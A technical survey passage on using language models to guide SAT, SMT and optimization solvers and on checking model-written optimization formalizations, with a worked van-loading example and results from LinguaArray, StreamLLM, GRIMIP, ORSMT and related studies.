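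Formulas about every position in an array are especially hard, because the solver has to guess which positions matter. Suppose a program writes a negative number at position *t*, and the formula asserts that every position in a range including *t* holds a nonnegative number. The solver finds the contradiction as soon as it checks *t*, but if it never picks *t*, it may search until its time runs out. In real formulas, layers of definitions often obscure which position is decisive.

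The model helps by proposing two kinds of item. An instantiation focus set lists positions or other terms to try, and LinguaArray replaces "for every *i*" with the claim for those terms alone. The new formula is weaker than the original, so "unsat" carries over. A constraint focus set lists extra conditions, such as *i* ≠ *j*. Adding them narrows the formula, so "sat" carries over. In simplified form, the proposals look like this:

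```
{"IFS": [{"quantifier": "q1", "witness_map": {"i": "t"}}]}
{"CFS": [{"constraint": "(not (= i j))"}]}
```

The proof that "unsat" carries over to the original formula requires the replacements to weaken that formula. Replacing "every position is fine" with "position *t* is fine" does weaken it, but the same replacement after a "not" turns "not every position is fine" into "position *t* is not fine", which is stronger, so "unsat" would no longer carry over. Before making any replacements, LinguaArray therefore rewrites the formula so that no "not" stands in front of a "for every".

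Ordinary code checks each proposal before the solver receives it. It discards items that it cannot parse, that use undeclared symbols or the wrong types, or that exceed size limits. A proposed term must also come with a value for every variable in the statement it refers to. The code never repairs an invalid item. The model may add an explanation and its own opinion of the answer, but neither reaches the solver. With DeepSeek-V3.2, these checks discarded 1.65% of the proposed constraints and 13.2% of the proposed terms. Hints need no fidelity check, because a well-formed but useless hint cannot produce a wrong verdict.

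One round goes as follows.

1. The model proposes terms, and the solver runs on the weaker formula. LinguaArray returns "unsat" if the solver does.
2. The model proposes constraints, and the solver runs on the narrower formula. LinguaArray returns "sat" if the solver does.
3. If the narrower formula is "unsat", the solver tests whether each added constraint follows from the original formula. If all of them do, LinguaArray returns "unsat".
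4. Otherwise, the failed proposals go into the model's next prompt.

After ten rounds without an answer, LinguaArray runs the solver on the original formula for whatever time remains. This is the fallback.

Lv and colleagues tested the system on 1,015 benchmark formulas with a limit of 1,200 seconds each, including time spent waiting for the model. They used two established solvers, Z3 and CVC5.

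| Source of the hints | Solved with Z3 | Solved with CVC5 |
|---|---|---|
| None, solver alone | 141 | 321 |
| LinguaArray with empty hints | 143 | 322 |
| LinguaArray with random hints | 436 | 445 |
| LinguaArray with DeepSeek-V3.2 | 701 | 659 |

The random hints were well-formed terms and constraints built from pieces of the formula. They account for slightly more than half of the improvement over empty hints with Z3, and slightly more than a third with CVC5. The model's choice of hints evidently helps, but so does trying any sensible hints. Changing the solver's settings does not fully replace the hints. Z3 and 21 configurations of CVC5 together solved 623 formulas, and LinguaArray with Z3 solved 256 that none of them could.

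Repeating a model-guided run can turn an answer into a timeout, but if the solver is sound, it cannot turn "sat" into "unsat". In three runs with the same setup and a newer DeepSeek model, LinguaArray solved 685, 692 and 692 formulas. It solved only 602 formulas in all three runs and 762 in at least one. A builder who needs repeatable results can save the accepted hints and reuse them instead of asking the model again.

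Hints also made easy problems slower. Z3 alone took 0.8 seconds on average for the formulas it solved, and LinguaArray took 77 seconds for the ones it solved. Since Z3 usually answers within a few seconds or not at all, a sensible harness would run it alone for perhaps ten seconds before calling the model. The fallback starts late, so it can miss a formula that needs nearly the full 1,200 seconds. It also cannot fix faults in the solver itself. Z3 failed with internal errors on all 137 formulas that involved floating-point numbers, and LinguaArray with Z3 solved none of them.

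### StreamLLM, where a hint may remove every solution

A builder can give up the guarantee in exchange for speed. *Generating Streamlining Constraints with Large Language Models* (Voboril, Peruvemba Ramaswamy and Szeider, 2024) describes StreamLLM, which uses a language model to generate streamliners, constraints that confine the search to a small part of the problem where solutions seem likely. "A must travel" is a streamliner for the van, since it cuts the number of loads to consider from sixteen to eight. A bad streamliner can remove every solution, so finding no solution to the streamlined problem doesn't prove that the original has none.

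StreamLLM tests constraints proposed by a language model on small instances of a problem before using them on large ones. The user supplies the problem in MiniZinc and about 15 small instances that the solver can finish in one to ten seconds. StreamLLM times the solver on them, then prompts GPT-4o or Claude 3.5 Sonnet for five constraints at a time. It runs each constraint on the small instances, allowing only as much time as the original problem took, and discards those that cause errors or time out on every instance. After ten minutes, it selects the three constraints that together save the most time. For a large instance, it runs the original problem and the three streamlined versions in parallel and stops when any of them produces a solution.

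The test instances took the solver between ten minutes and two hours without help. For three of the seven problems (sequencing cars on an assembly line, arranging golfers into groups and coloring hypergraphs), some runs cut the solving time by 98% or more. The savings were smallest for a block-design problem whose statement already contained some constraints of this kind. These figures leave out the ten minutes spent finding the constraints, which cancels much of the benefit for instances that take less than 20 minutes without help. The figures also measure elapsed time, and since four parallel runs use four processors, total computing falls only if the elapsed time falls by more than 75%.

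Of the 21 constraints that StreamLLM selected, 11 removed all solutions from at least one test instance. One of these, for a solitaire card game called Black Hole, fixed a single variable at 26. It gave the fastest run on 60% of the test instances but made 32% unsolvable. StreamLLM could still benefit from it because a solver was also running on the original problem.

The other ten constraints left every test instance solvable. After inspecting them, Voboril and colleagues judged that seven always preserve at least one solution, although they did not formally verify two of these. Whether the remaining three do is unresolved, and more testing would not settle it. A constraint that makes 10% of instances unsolvable has about a 21% chance of passing 15 independent tests.

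All the test instances had solutions. Solving a streamlined version can't prove that an instance has no solution unless someone has proved the added constraint safe. Otherwise, the solver must run the original problem, which takes as long as before. That run is necessary for correctness in such cases, whereas the fallback in LinguaArray only helps to find an answer.

A model asked only for safe constraints may still propose unsafe ones. *Streamliners for Answer Set Programming* (Voboril, Gebser and colleagues, 2026) applied the method to another solver language with five newer models, including Claude 4.5 Sonnet and Gemini 3 Pro. The prompt asked only for constraints that either follow from the problem or remove duplicate solutions, but 17% of the suggestions removed every solution from at least one training instance, and another 19% had syntax errors. About half (52%) made the solver faster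 on some training instance. Choosing the fastest version for each test instance in hindsight would have cut total running time by 47% to 79%. Timing tests can also mislead, as random variation made one selected "constraint" look useful when it was only a comment, which the solver ignores.

### How a safe hint can change the load that comes back

A starting load leaves the best load as it was, but it can still change which load the solver returns.

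Optimizers usually stop when they can prove that their best solution is close enough to the optimum. For the van, the solver keeps a record of the best load found so far and an upper bound on the worth of any load. The relative gap between them is

(bound − worth of the best load found) / worth of the best load found.

Suppose the model suggests starting from A and D, worth 45, and the solver has a tolerance of 10%. Allowing pallets to be split gives an upper bound of 49.2, so the gap is (49.2 − 45) / 45, or 9.3%, and the solver stops and returns A and D. It could lower the bound to 49 because every pallet's worth is a whole number, but the gap would still be 8.9%, within the tolerance. With a tolerance of zero, the solver has to keep searching, and it returns B and C, worth 48. A real optimizer would solve a problem with four pallets almost instantly, but on a large problem the bound can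 take hours to come down.

The solver is correct to stop at 45, because a 10% tolerance accepts any load worth at least 44.7. Either the pair A and D or the pair B and C qualifies, and the hint determines which one the dispatcher gets. The hint can also change the answer when there is a time limit, sometimes for the better. If the solver would have found only B and D (worth 39) before time ran out, starting from A and D raises the result to 45.

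Extra time doesn't help some solvers. A local search repeatedly makes the best small change to its current solution and stops when no small change improves it. Here, a small change means adding, removing or swapping one pallet. From A and D, swapping D for B or C makes the van overweight, and swapping A for B or C lowers the worth to 39, so the search stops at 45 even with time left. If it starts instead from B and D, a worse load worth 39, it swaps D for C and reaches 48.

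| Model's advice | How the solver runs | Load returned | Worth |
|---|---|---|---|
| Try A first | To completion, zero tolerance | B + C | 48 |
| A must travel | To completion, zero tolerance | A + D | 45 |
| Start from A + D | 10% tolerance | A + D | 45 |
| Start from A + D | Zero tolerance | B + C | 48 |
| Start from A + D | Time limit before it finds B + C | A + D | 45 |
| Start from A + D | Local search | A + D | 45 |
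| Start from B + D | Local search | B + C | 48 |

When solutions tie, a hint can affect which one an exact solver returns, even if the solver runs to completion. If the van's limit drops to 900 kg, B and D together are worth 39, and so are C and D. Advice to try C first could then determine which pair is loaded. That is harmless if the pallets are interchangeable, but if B and C belong to different customers, the advice could determine whose delivery waits. A tie-breaking rule, such as sending the oldest order first, removes this influence. The company should supply the rule, because it is part of the problem and not a hint.

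Solver settings also need to be sorted into hints, which only guide the search, and settings that can change the result. The order in which the solver explores possibilities is a hint. The stopping tolerance, the time limit and the choice between exact and local search can all change the result. So can a tolerance on the constraints, which lets a slightly overweight load count as fitting. The harness should fix these settings and let the model choose only from a list of settings that affect the order of the search.

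Even correct information can slow an optimizer down. Goldberg, Poss and Marmor (2026), in *Robust Extensible Bin Packing and a Convex Knapsack Problem*, studied how to assign jobs such as surgical operations to shifts by solving a series of similar problems in Gurobi. They passed each solution on to the next problem, either as a starting solution or as looser hints about individual variables. With 90 jobs, the average time fell from 4,075 seconds without help to 472 seconds with starting solutions and 899 seconds with hints. With 20 jobs and a tighter tolerance, it rose from 1,379 seconds to 1,905 with starting solutions and 1,656 with hints, because one run of each kind reached the time limit. Both kinds of help came from the solver itself, and a language model's guesses are unlikely to be more dependable.

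Goldberg and colleagues also solve the intermediate problems with a loose tolerance, often 20%, and tighten it to 5% or 1% before accepting a final answer. This approach suits an advisory system. A van system, for example, could use a 10% tolerance while the dispatcher compares options and zero for the load that goes on the loading sheet.

### What a bad forecast can cost

A hint that can't make the answer wrong can still waste the solver's effort, and research on algorithms with predictions gives precise limits on how much. *Algorithms with Predictions* (Mitzenmacher and Vassilvitskii, 2020) measures an algorithm by its competitive ratio, which is the largest value, over all possible cases, of the algorithm's cost divided by the lowest cost achievable with full knowledge. An algorithm is α-consistent if this ratio approaches α as the prediction's error falls to zero, and β-robust if the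 ratio never exceeds β, however bad the prediction is.

A bad hint about where to start searching a sorted list need not slow the search much, and it doesn't change the result. Someone looking for an Agatha Christie novel on an alphabetical shelf starts near the beginning. If that guess is off by η places, a search that widens outward from it needs at most about 2 log₂ η comparisons, or about six for an error of eight places. In a list of a million entries, the worst possible guess would require about 40 comparisons, compared with 20 for an ordinary search that ignores the hint.

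In other problems, such as ski rental, trusting a forecast is riskier. A skier can rent skis for 1 a day or buy them for *b*, and has only a forecast of how many days the season will last. Mitzenmacher and Vassilvitskii give a rule with a trust parameter λ between 0 and 1, where smaller values mean more trust. If the forecast is more than *b* days, the skier buys on day λ*b*, and otherwise on day *b*/λ, rounding up in both cases. The rule is (1 + λ)-consistent and (1 + 1/λ)-robust.

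With *b* = 10 and λ = 0.5, the skier buys on day 5 if the forecast is for a long season and on day 20 if it is for a short one. The skier spends at most 1.5 times the optimal cost if the forecast is perfect, and at most 3 times the optimal cost for any forecast.

| Forecast | Days skied | Skier pays | Lowest possible | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| More than 10 days, right | 30 | 4 + 10 = 14 | 10 | 1.4 |
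| More than 10 days, wrong | 5 | 4 + 10 = 14 | 5 | 2.8 |
| At most 10 days, right | 6 | 6 | 6 | 1.0 |
| At most 10 days, wrong | 30 | 19 + 10 = 29 | 10 | 2.9 |

A skier who always follows the forecast pays the minimum when it is right. But if it wrongly predicts a short season, the skier keeps renting and pays 200 over 200 days, which is 20 times the minimum, and this ratio grows without limit as the season gets longer. Ignoring the forecast and always buying on day 10 never costs more than 1.9 times the minimum.

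Trusting advice unavoidably weakens the guarantee when the advice is wrong. Angelopoulos, Dürr and colleagues (2019), in *Online Computation with Untrusted Advice*, prove that no deterministic rule with a ratio of 1.4 for correct advice can guarantee better than 2.8 for wrong advice. Suppose the season lasts 15 days and the advice is correct. The minimum cost is 10, so the skier can spend at most 14, which means buying on some day *j* no later than day 5. Now give the same advice to someone who stops skiing on day *j*. That person pays *j* − 1 + 10, but renting would have cost only *j*. The ratio is 1 + 9/*j*, which is at least 2.8. The proof holds for advice of any length, so a more detailed forecast would not help.

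*Online Algorithms with Unreliable Guidance* (Dallot, Emek and colleagues, 2026) offers a general method for problems that require a sequence of decisions. At each step, the algorithm follows the advice with probability τ and otherwise does what it would have done without advice. For example, a computer may have to choose which 100 items to keep in fast memory. Without advice, the standard algorithm's expected number of misses is at most about 10.4 times that of the best possible choices. With τ = 0.5, this bound falls to 4 for perfect advice and rises to about 20.7 for the worst possible advice. For advice between these extremes, the analysis assumes that each piece is bad independently of the others, which is doubtful for a language model because it may misread every problem of a certain type.

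A harness can get a similar guarantee for solving time by alternating equally between the original problem and the hinted one. If either run would finish alone in *T* seconds, one of them will finish within about 2*T* seconds, not counting the model's time. Suppose the van's solver needs 60 seconds without a hint. A hint that cuts this to 5 seconds gives an answer within about 10 seconds, and a useless hint delays the answer to 120 seconds at most. The rules above about which results carry over still apply.

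These bounds limit the harm from bad advice, but only if the other inputs are correct. The proofs allow the forecast to be wrong but assume the purchase price is right. Suppose the skis really cost 100 and the model enters 10. After a wrong long forecast, the skier buys on day 5, stops skiing that day and has paid 104, where renting would have cost 5. The ratio is 20.8, which exceeds the rule's bound of 3 because that bound holds only if the price entered is correct. In the van problem, a robust solver can recover from a bad starting load but not from an incorrect capacity of 1,100 kg or a mistake in the original problem statement.

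### Whether model-chosen settings save time

Safe advice is useful only if it saves more work than it adds. Gurobi has over 200 settings, and a poor choice can slow it down greatly. In *GRIMIP*, Luo, Wang and colleagues (2026) first asked three models to recommend settings for 100 hard problems in a single attempt. Their score adds up the gap between the best solution and the bound over the running time, so a lower score means faster progress. Compared with Gurobi's defaults, the score got 2.0% worse with DeepSeek-V3.2-Exp and 3.6% worse with GPT-5.5, and improved by 1.1% with Claude Opus 4.7. The recommended settings beat the defaults on 44% to 55% of the problems, about what guessing would achieve.

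Letting the model learn from trial runs worked much better. GRIMIP runs the solver for 30 seconds, gives the model statistics about the problem and that run, and has it pick six settings to adjust. The model first proposes five configurations, then suggests more and predicts how well each will do. A standard formula picks the most promising one, and the solver tests it. On one set of problems, this took about 11 trial runs per problem. Across five sets of hard problems, the resulting settings improved the average score by 12.7% to 45.6%.

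Some of that gain comes from trying several configurations. On MIPLIB, a library of varied problems, the same number of random configurations improved the score by 9.9%, compared with 12.7% for GRIMIP. On another set, random configurations more than doubled the score while GRIMIP cut it by 45.6%, so the model's contribution varies a lot by problem type. A harness can avoid the worst outcomes by including the default settings in the trials and keeping the configuration that does best.

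The reported improvements measure the solver's performance after the settings are chosen and leave out the trial runs needed to choose them. GRIMIP gave no improvement on two sets of easier problems, and Luo and colleagues say that nobody would tune settings for these in practice because tuning takes far longer than solving. The four-pallet van is an extreme example. Tuning makes more sense for a fleet plan that a company solves every night, provided that settings chosen for one night still help on later nights.

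The model predicted which configuration would do better more accurately than it predicted the scores themselves. When the researchers tested all the candidates in one set of problems, the model had ranked 70% of pairs correctly, but only 48% of the true scores fell within its stated margins, compared with the expected 68% or so. This accuracy is good enough for an advisor because the solver measures each chosen configuration before the system adopts it.

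Plain search can also beat a model. *SimulCost* (Cao, Lai and colleagues, 2026) tested models on choosing settings for 11 physics simulators, typically settings such as the spacing of the grid on which the simulator calculates. A fine grid takes much longer to run, but a coarse one can give wrong results, so grid spacing is not purely a hint. A choice counted as successful only if the result met a required accuracy.

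The models' first guesses succeeded 45% to 62% of the time, and 34% to 50% when the task required high accuracy. With up to ten attempts and feedback after each, the models succeeded 66% to 81% of the time. But this trial and error used 1.5 to 2.7 times as much computing as an ordinary scan, which tries values in a fixed order until the result is accurate enough. Adding worked examples to the prompt improved the first guesses but made the repeated attempts worse, because the models stayed too close to the values in the examples. Cao and colleagues recommend that the model call a scanning program instead of adjusting the value itself.

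The comparison favors scanning because the researchers removed tasks that the scan could not solve, and because each task usually involved a single setting. Scanning 20 values for one setting takes 20 runs, but trying every combination for ten settings would take about ten trillion.

A language model seems to have an advantage when many values must be adjusted together. In *Agentic Calibration of Grey-Box Simulation Models*, Gómez-Guillén, Díaz and colleagues (2026) had a model adjust ten parameters of an anal cancer simulation until its output matched published incidence figures. They gave the model a description of each parameter and the amount by which the last attempt had missed each target. It reached a lower error in 16 simulation runs than a leading numerical method did in 110, although each step took longer and the process is not guaranteed to converge. When the researchers required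 the parameters to be medically plausible, the two methods reached similar errors.

That was one simulation of one disease, and its parameters determine what it predicts, so they are not hints. Matching published figures is only a partial check on the model's proposals, because data of this kind often fit several sets of parameters about equally well. As with two loads of equal worth, whatever proposes the sets can then influence which one the researchers use, and the sets may differ in what they predict about a new treatment.

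## Checking a problem that the model has written for the solver

Suppose the dispatcher adds that pallets B and C may not travel together, because one holds food and the other cleaning fluid. The tool `best_load` has no argument for such a rule, so the model writes the whole problem for a general solver. A correct formalization is:

```
maximize    30a + 24b + 24c + 15d
subject to  600a + 500b + 500c + 400d <= 1000
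            b + c <= 1
            a, b, c, d each 0 or 1
```

Each letter is 1 if that pallet travels and 0 if it stays behind. The best load is now A and D, worth 45. If the model leaves out the line b + c ≤ 1, the solver returns B and C, worth 48, and correctly proves that no load in the problem it received is worth more. The model did no arithmetic and never overruled the solver, but it still determined what went in the van, because the constraints it wrote set which loads the solver could consider.

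Zhang, Zhou and colleagues (2026) report a case in *ORSMT* where a small model had to find the cheapest mix of four tour packages, subject to two capacity limits and two minimum quality requirements. The model left the quality requirements out of both its formula and its program, so the cheapest plan was to buy nothing, at a cost of 0. With the requirements included, the cheapest plan costs 16,300.

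### Where the errors occur

In *OptArgus* (Li, Guo and colleagues, 2026), operations-research experts sorted such errors into 83 types: 18 in the objective, 18 in the variables, 31 in the constraints and 16 in the code. Their scheme has no separate family for data errors, but the table below gives them their own row because different checks catch them. Each row changes one thing in the correct van problem.

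| Part | Error | What the solver returns |
|---|---|---|
| Objective | Adds up weight instead of worth | A and D, the right load by luck |
| Variables | Allows split pallets | A and four fifths of B, worth 49.2 |
| Constraints | Omits the rule about B and C | B and C, worth 48 |
| Data | Swaps the weights of A and D | A with B or C, "worth 54", really 1,100 kg |
| Code | Formula has the rule, program lacks it | B and C, worth 48 |

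The first row shows that a wrong problem can still produce the right answer. Li and colleagues found that for some models, up to 31.1% of the outputs that matched the reference value still contained an error. Their detector sends each formalization to four specialist agents, one per family, and raised fewer false alarms than a single agent reviewing everything. All the agents are language models, though, so their findings still need confirming.

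### Comparing the numbers with the request

The easiest check is to confirm that the formalization uses the numbers in the request. Li and Hai (2026), in *Falsification-Based Verification of LLM-Generated Optimization Models*, build this check into the writing process. A model first lists every number in the text with its role, such as a capacity, a requirement, a cost or an amount used per item, and code checks that each listed value appears in the text. In a second pass, a model writes the formalization using only labels for the numbers (`weight_A`, for example), and code fills in the values. Code rejects a formalization that uses an unknown label or leaves out a listed number.

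This stops the model from miscopying 600 as 60 while it writes the constraints. It doesn't stop the model from attaching `weight_A` to pallet D, because every number is still present. It also can't detect that the rule "B and C may not travel together" is missing, because that rule contains no number to compare. The faulty formalization still uses all nine numbers in the van request (a capacity, four weights and four worths).

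### Changing one input and predicting the response

If the van's capacity rises, the best load cannot become worth less, because every load that fitted before still fits. A formalization that violates this rule is wrong, and we can detect the error without knowing the right answer. Li and Hai turn this kind of reasoning into a set of automatic tests, which they call falsification because the tests can prove a formalization wrong but cannot prove it correct.

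1. Check that the formalization maximizes or minimizes as the request asks.
2. Raise and lower each limit, and check that the best value never moves in the wrong direction. Do the same for costs, rewards and amounts used.
3. Allow fractions, solve at three evenly spaced values of a limit, and check for diminishing returns. In a maximization problem, the second increase in capacity must not add more than the first.
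4. Make one item prohibitively expensive or heavy, and check that the result equals the result with that item forbidden.
5. In a cost problem, set every requirement to zero and check that the cost is zero, provided nothing else forces spending.
6. Swap all the data of two interchangeable items, and check that the best value stays the same.
7. Report each failed test with the number and the prediction involved.

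Another test sets a capacity to zero, or a requirement very high, and checks that the problem then has no solution. This test is valid only if a correct formalization would also have no solution, so it requires a formalization known to be correct. It does not apply to the van, for example, because leaving the van empty is an acceptable solution when its capacity is zero.

Li and Hai prove that a faithful formalization passes every test. The tests flagged none of 326 correct formalizations from a public benchmark, and a full set of tests took about 25 solver runs and 0.014 seconds. An older method, ReLoop, cuts each capacity to a thousandth of its value and flags the formalization if the optimal value changes by less than 5%. Li and Hai's version of that test flagged 54.9% of the same correct formalizations, because the optimal value need not change when the original capacity had room to spare.

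The tests miss many faults. Li and Hai planted 6,947 errors, one at a time, in the correct formalizations and ran the tests with and without access to the correct structure.

| Planted error | Caught with the correct structure | Caught without it |
|---|---|---|
| Maximize and minimize reversed | 100% | 100% |
| Constraint reversed | 73.3% | 49.6% |
| Limit fixed in the code | 60.8% | 37.5% |
| Term missing from the objective | 44.2% | 19.9% |
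| Constraint left out | 42.9% | 0% |
| Two limits swapped | 41.4% | 16.5% |
| One number ten times too large | 38.8% | 38.5% |
| Whole objective doubled | 0% | 0% |
| Redundant constraint added | 0% | 0% |

Doubling the objective is harmless because the same load is still the best one. A redundant constraint is harmless for the values tested but could affect the result for others.

The zero for omitted constraints follows from how the method works. A formalization with a missing constraint is a coherent statement of a different problem and responds to changes correctly for that problem, as the van example shows.

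| Capacity (kg) | Best worth with the rule | Best worth without it |
|---|---|---|
| 900 | 39 | 39 |
| 1,000 | 45 | 48 |
| 1,100 | 54 | 54 |
| 1,400 | 54 | 63 |
| 1,500 | 69 | 69 |

The values in neither column fall as capacity rises, so both formalizations pass the direction test. Access to the correct structure would not help either, because the rule contains no number that a test could push to an extreme. Li and Hai describe a similar gap in a depot-planning problem. Deleting the rule that one depot can ship only if it is operating lowered the apparent cost from $2,760 to $2,150, and no test failed.

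Unit errors escape for a different reason. Suppose the formalization multiplies A's weight by ten. Raising that weight still never increases the best worth, so every test that changes one number passes. Only the swap test can reveal the error. The rule treats A and D alike, so exchanging their data in a correct formalization leaves the best worth at 45. In the faulty one, A counts as 6,000 kg, and the best load is D with B or C, worth 39. After the exchange, the best load is D alone with A's old data, and the drop in worth from 39 to 30 reveals the error.

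The guarantee against false alarms also assumes that the numbers' roles are labeled correctly. When Qwen2.5-7B did the labeling, the tests flagged 155 of 562 formalizations that gave the right value. Reviewers found that 119 of the 155 were faithful and the labels were wrong. Another 31 had wrong labels and an unrelated fault in the formalization, and in the remaining five the test had found a real fault. By Li and Hai's count, skipping a test whenever the formalization used a number in a way that contradicted the number's label cut the false alarms from 155 to 13. It also reduced the share of wrong formalizations caught from 27.6% to 15.9%.

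Another model asked for a verdict catches more faulty formalizations than the tests do, but its rejection is weaker evidence of a fault. On a set of 132 faulty and 60 correct formalizations, DeepSeek-V4-flash identified 91.7% of the faulty ones but rejected 20% of the correct ones. The tests caught 47.7% of the faulty ones and rejected none of the correct ones. Li and Hai suggest acting on the failed tests first and treating the model's objections as advice for a reviewer. That seems right, as long as the labels on the numbers have been checked.

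### Why equal answers do not prove equal problems

A second formalization can supply the missing rule. A different model should write it from the dispatcher's message, without seeing the first. If one version returns 48 and the other 45, the harness should hold the result and compare the two formalizations.

Even then, several versions can share a mistake. Li and Hai had models write eight versions of each problem in the same benchmark and took the most common answer. This raised accuracy from 35.1% to 39.3% for Qwen2.5-7B, and from 82.4% to 83.2% for DeepSeek-V4-flash. For 12.3% of the problems, none of DeepSeek's eight versions gave the benchmark's answer, so no method of choosing among them could have matched it.

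Agreement on the optimal value is also weak evidence that two formalizations are equivalent. If the van can carry 1,100 kg, the formalizations with and without the rule both return 54, because A and B are the best load either way. If neither version has a solution, there are no optimal values to compare. In a large test by Zhang and colleagues, comparing optimal values missed 43.8% of the 10,781 edited formalizations that provably differed from their originals, and 53.5% of those with deleted constraints.

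*ORGEval* (Wang, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) compares the structure of two formalizations instead of their answers. Each variable and each constraint becomes a point in a graph. A line joins a variable to every constraint that uses it and is labelled with the coefficient, such as 600 for pallet A in the weight limit. The points are labelled with the remaining details, such as a constraint's limit and whether a variable must be a whole number. Two formalizations match if renaming and reordering can turn one graph into the other. The correct formalization of the van problem has constraint points for weight and for the rule, but the faulty one has only the weight point, so the graphs differ at every capacity.

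The standard algorithm for comparing graphs can treat two different graphs as identical. Wang and colleagues prove that this cannot happen under a certain condition, and ORGEval checks that condition before it accepts a match. They also tested each formalization on five random data sets. More than 60% could not be compared by solving them, because they had no solution with the random data, and about 6% of the remaining comparisons gave different results on different data. ORGEval's results were the same on all five data sets.

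ORGEval needs a known correct formalization, so it suits a benchmark better than a live request. It is also strict by design, and counts a formalization as different if it adds a variable for the van's unused capacity, which changes the graph but not the best load. In a smaller test by Zhang and colleagues, a structural comparison of this kind caught all 562 changed formalizations but accepted only 36.6% of 787 equivalent ones. Using it to block live answers would therefore reject many correct formalizations.

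### Testing for logical equivalence

Zhang and colleagues' system, ORSMT, avoids both problems by using an SMT solver to check whether two formalizations allow the same decisions. It usually compares a model's written mathematics with its program. ORSMT runs the program to capture the actual problem it passes to the optimizer. It then matches the variables that represent decisions, ignores helper variables, and gives the SMT solver the following question about the van.

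1. Is there a load that the mathematics allows and the program forbids?
2. Is there a load that the program allows and the mathematics forbids?
3. Are there two loads that the mathematics and the program rank differently?
4. Is there a load that the formalization allows but that breaks a requirement in the request?
5. Does the reported load fit, have the reported worth, and have no better alternative?

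If *M* is the set of loads the mathematics allows and *P* the set the program allows, the first two questions are whether *M* \ *P* and *P* \ *M* contain any loads. The mathematics and the program are equivalent if both differences are empty, the third answer is also no, and at least one load is possible. For each yes, the solver returns an example. If the mathematics has the rule about B and C but the program lacks it, the solver answers the second question with the load B and C, even at 1,100 kg, where the mathematics and the program have the same best value.

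With a van capacity of 900 kg, ORSMT finds no difference, because B and C are too heavy to travel together anyway. ORSMT fills in the data before it compares, so its proof covers only this van on this day. The harness should repeat the comparison whenever the numbers change, because a program that passed for the small van could wrongly put B and C together in a larger one.

In one recorded case, a transport problem, the mathematical formulation required at least as many planes as boats, and the program required the reverse. Both gave the benchmark's answer of 623 because the best plan used 89 trains and no planes or boats. ORSMT found the contradiction by producing a plan with one plane, which only the formulation allowed, and a plan with one boat and one train, which only the program allowed.

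Zhang and colleagues used ORSMT to check whether a model's program matched the mathematics it had written for the same problem. They tested it on 3,034 problems, each attempted by six sizes of Qwen2.5. Of the 18,204 outputs, 17.6% had no usable mathematics and 32.9% had no usable program. ORSMT proved that 7,867 pairs of mathematics and program matched and 1,905 did not. Among 951 pairs that it could compare constraint by constraint, the program omitted a constraint from the mathematics in 415 and added one in 546; some did both. Qwen2.5 is an old family of models, and current models would probably do better.

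ORSMT repairs a mismatch in two ways. The first uses ordinary code and no language model. If the mathematics is readable, the code generates a new program from it. Otherwise, the code writes out the mathematics from the captured program. This method alone raised the share of matching pairs from 43.2% to 86.4%. The second method sends the request and any counterexample to a language model for revision. ORSMT adopts a revision only if it passes the required checks, and keeps the original if none does.

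After both kinds of repair, 88.2% of outputs matched, but the share with the right answer rose only from 27.1% to 40.2%. More than half of the matching pairs were therefore consistent but wrong. If the mathematics lacks the rule about B and C, a program generated from it will lack the rule too. The same limit appeared when Zhang and colleagues added ORSMT to OptiMind, a stronger system for writing optimization problems. Matches rose from 74.3% to 96.8%, while correct answers rose only from 62.1% to 62.8%.

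Only the fourth question can reveal a rule missing from both versions. For the van, the solver searches for a load that the formalization allows and that contains both B and C, and it immediately finds one. But somebody has to state the requirement separately first. In an audit of 654 pairs, ORSMT confirmed every listed requirement in 293 and found a broken one in 54. Another 75 broke only conventions about symmetry, and 232 remained undecided. ORSMT also struggles with large problems. Within ten seconds it settled 94.6% of the 3,034 problems, but only four of the 14 with a thousand constraints or more. The harness should treat an undecided comparison as a failed check.

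### Which checks need a known correct formalization

| Check | Needs one? | Catches the missing rule? |
|---|---|---|
| Numbers against the request | No | No |
| Direction, curvature and swap tests | No | No |
| Tests that expect no solution | Yes | No |
| Best values of two versions | No | At 1,000 kg but not 1,100, if the other version has the rule |
| Logical equivalence of two versions | No | At both, if the other version has the rule |
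| Logical test of one requirement | No, but needs that requirement | Yes, at both |
| Graph comparison | Yes | Yes |
| Approval by a person | No | If the person notices |

Every check that catches the missing rule compares the formalization with another statement of the problem. That statement can come from a second model, a reference or a person, but only the dispatcher is certain to know what they meant.

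### Having a person approve the exact statement

Few dispatchers can read `b + c <= 1`, so something has to put the formalization back into words. *Opt-Verifier* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) uses models for this. One agent describes the formalization's structure in words, and another compares that description with the structure it infers from the request. A second pair of agents explains the solution and checks it for absurdities. This can reveal missing rules that the request never stated because people take them for granted, such as the rule that water flowing into an intermediate reservoir must also flow out.

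Opt-Verifier solved 64.3% of the problems in five benchmarks, compared with 50.6% for the best earlier prompting method in the same test. When Zhang and colleagues applied Opt-Verifier to their Qwen2.5 outputs, it produced a net gain of 2,139 correct answers but turned 511 right answers into wrong ones. It is also risky to show a dispatcher a model's description of a formalization, because the model might write "B and C travel separately" when the formalization has no such constraint.

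ABDA-NL (Bowers, Caminada and colleagues, 2026) is a program for exploring legal and everyday arguments. The user types a new rule in plain English, and a model proposes a formal version. Code rejects malformed proposals and unknown names, and the model gets at most three attempts. A second model may add warnings, which don't block anything. The program then shows the user the formal rule beside a sentence generated from it with fixed templates, and the user chooses to apply the rule, refine it or cancel. The reasoning engine, which contains no language model, works out what follows from the rule.

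The templates ensure that the sentence follows the formal rule, but they take their wording from a glossary, and the model writes the entry for any new symbol. In a van system built this way, the model could write b + d ≤ 1 and describe *d* as "pallet C", so that the sentence would look right even though the rule was wrong. The names should therefore come from the warehouse record.

Bowers and colleagues do not report testing whether users notice bad proposals, and there are reasons to doubt that they do. ABDA-NL's sentences use "necessarily" for rules without exceptions and "normally" for rules that allow them, and a hurried reader could easily miss the difference. Specialists also make mistakes with formal statements. Li and Hai found that the published formalization and the published answer disagreed in 18 of 207 benchmark problems.

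A missing rule is harder to notice than a wrong one, because the reader sees nothing to object to. ABDA-NL reduces this risk by handling one new rule at a time, so the user still remembers what to look for. When a model writes the whole problem at once, the reviewer should start from the request and look for the line that implements each sentence. Zhang and colleagues had a model review answers in two ways. It flagged 11 of 576 wrong answers when asked for one overall judgment, and 410 when asked to match every constraint to a sentence and list any requirement that no constraint covered. The second method also flagged 373 of 876 right answers, so someone has to decide which objections are valid.

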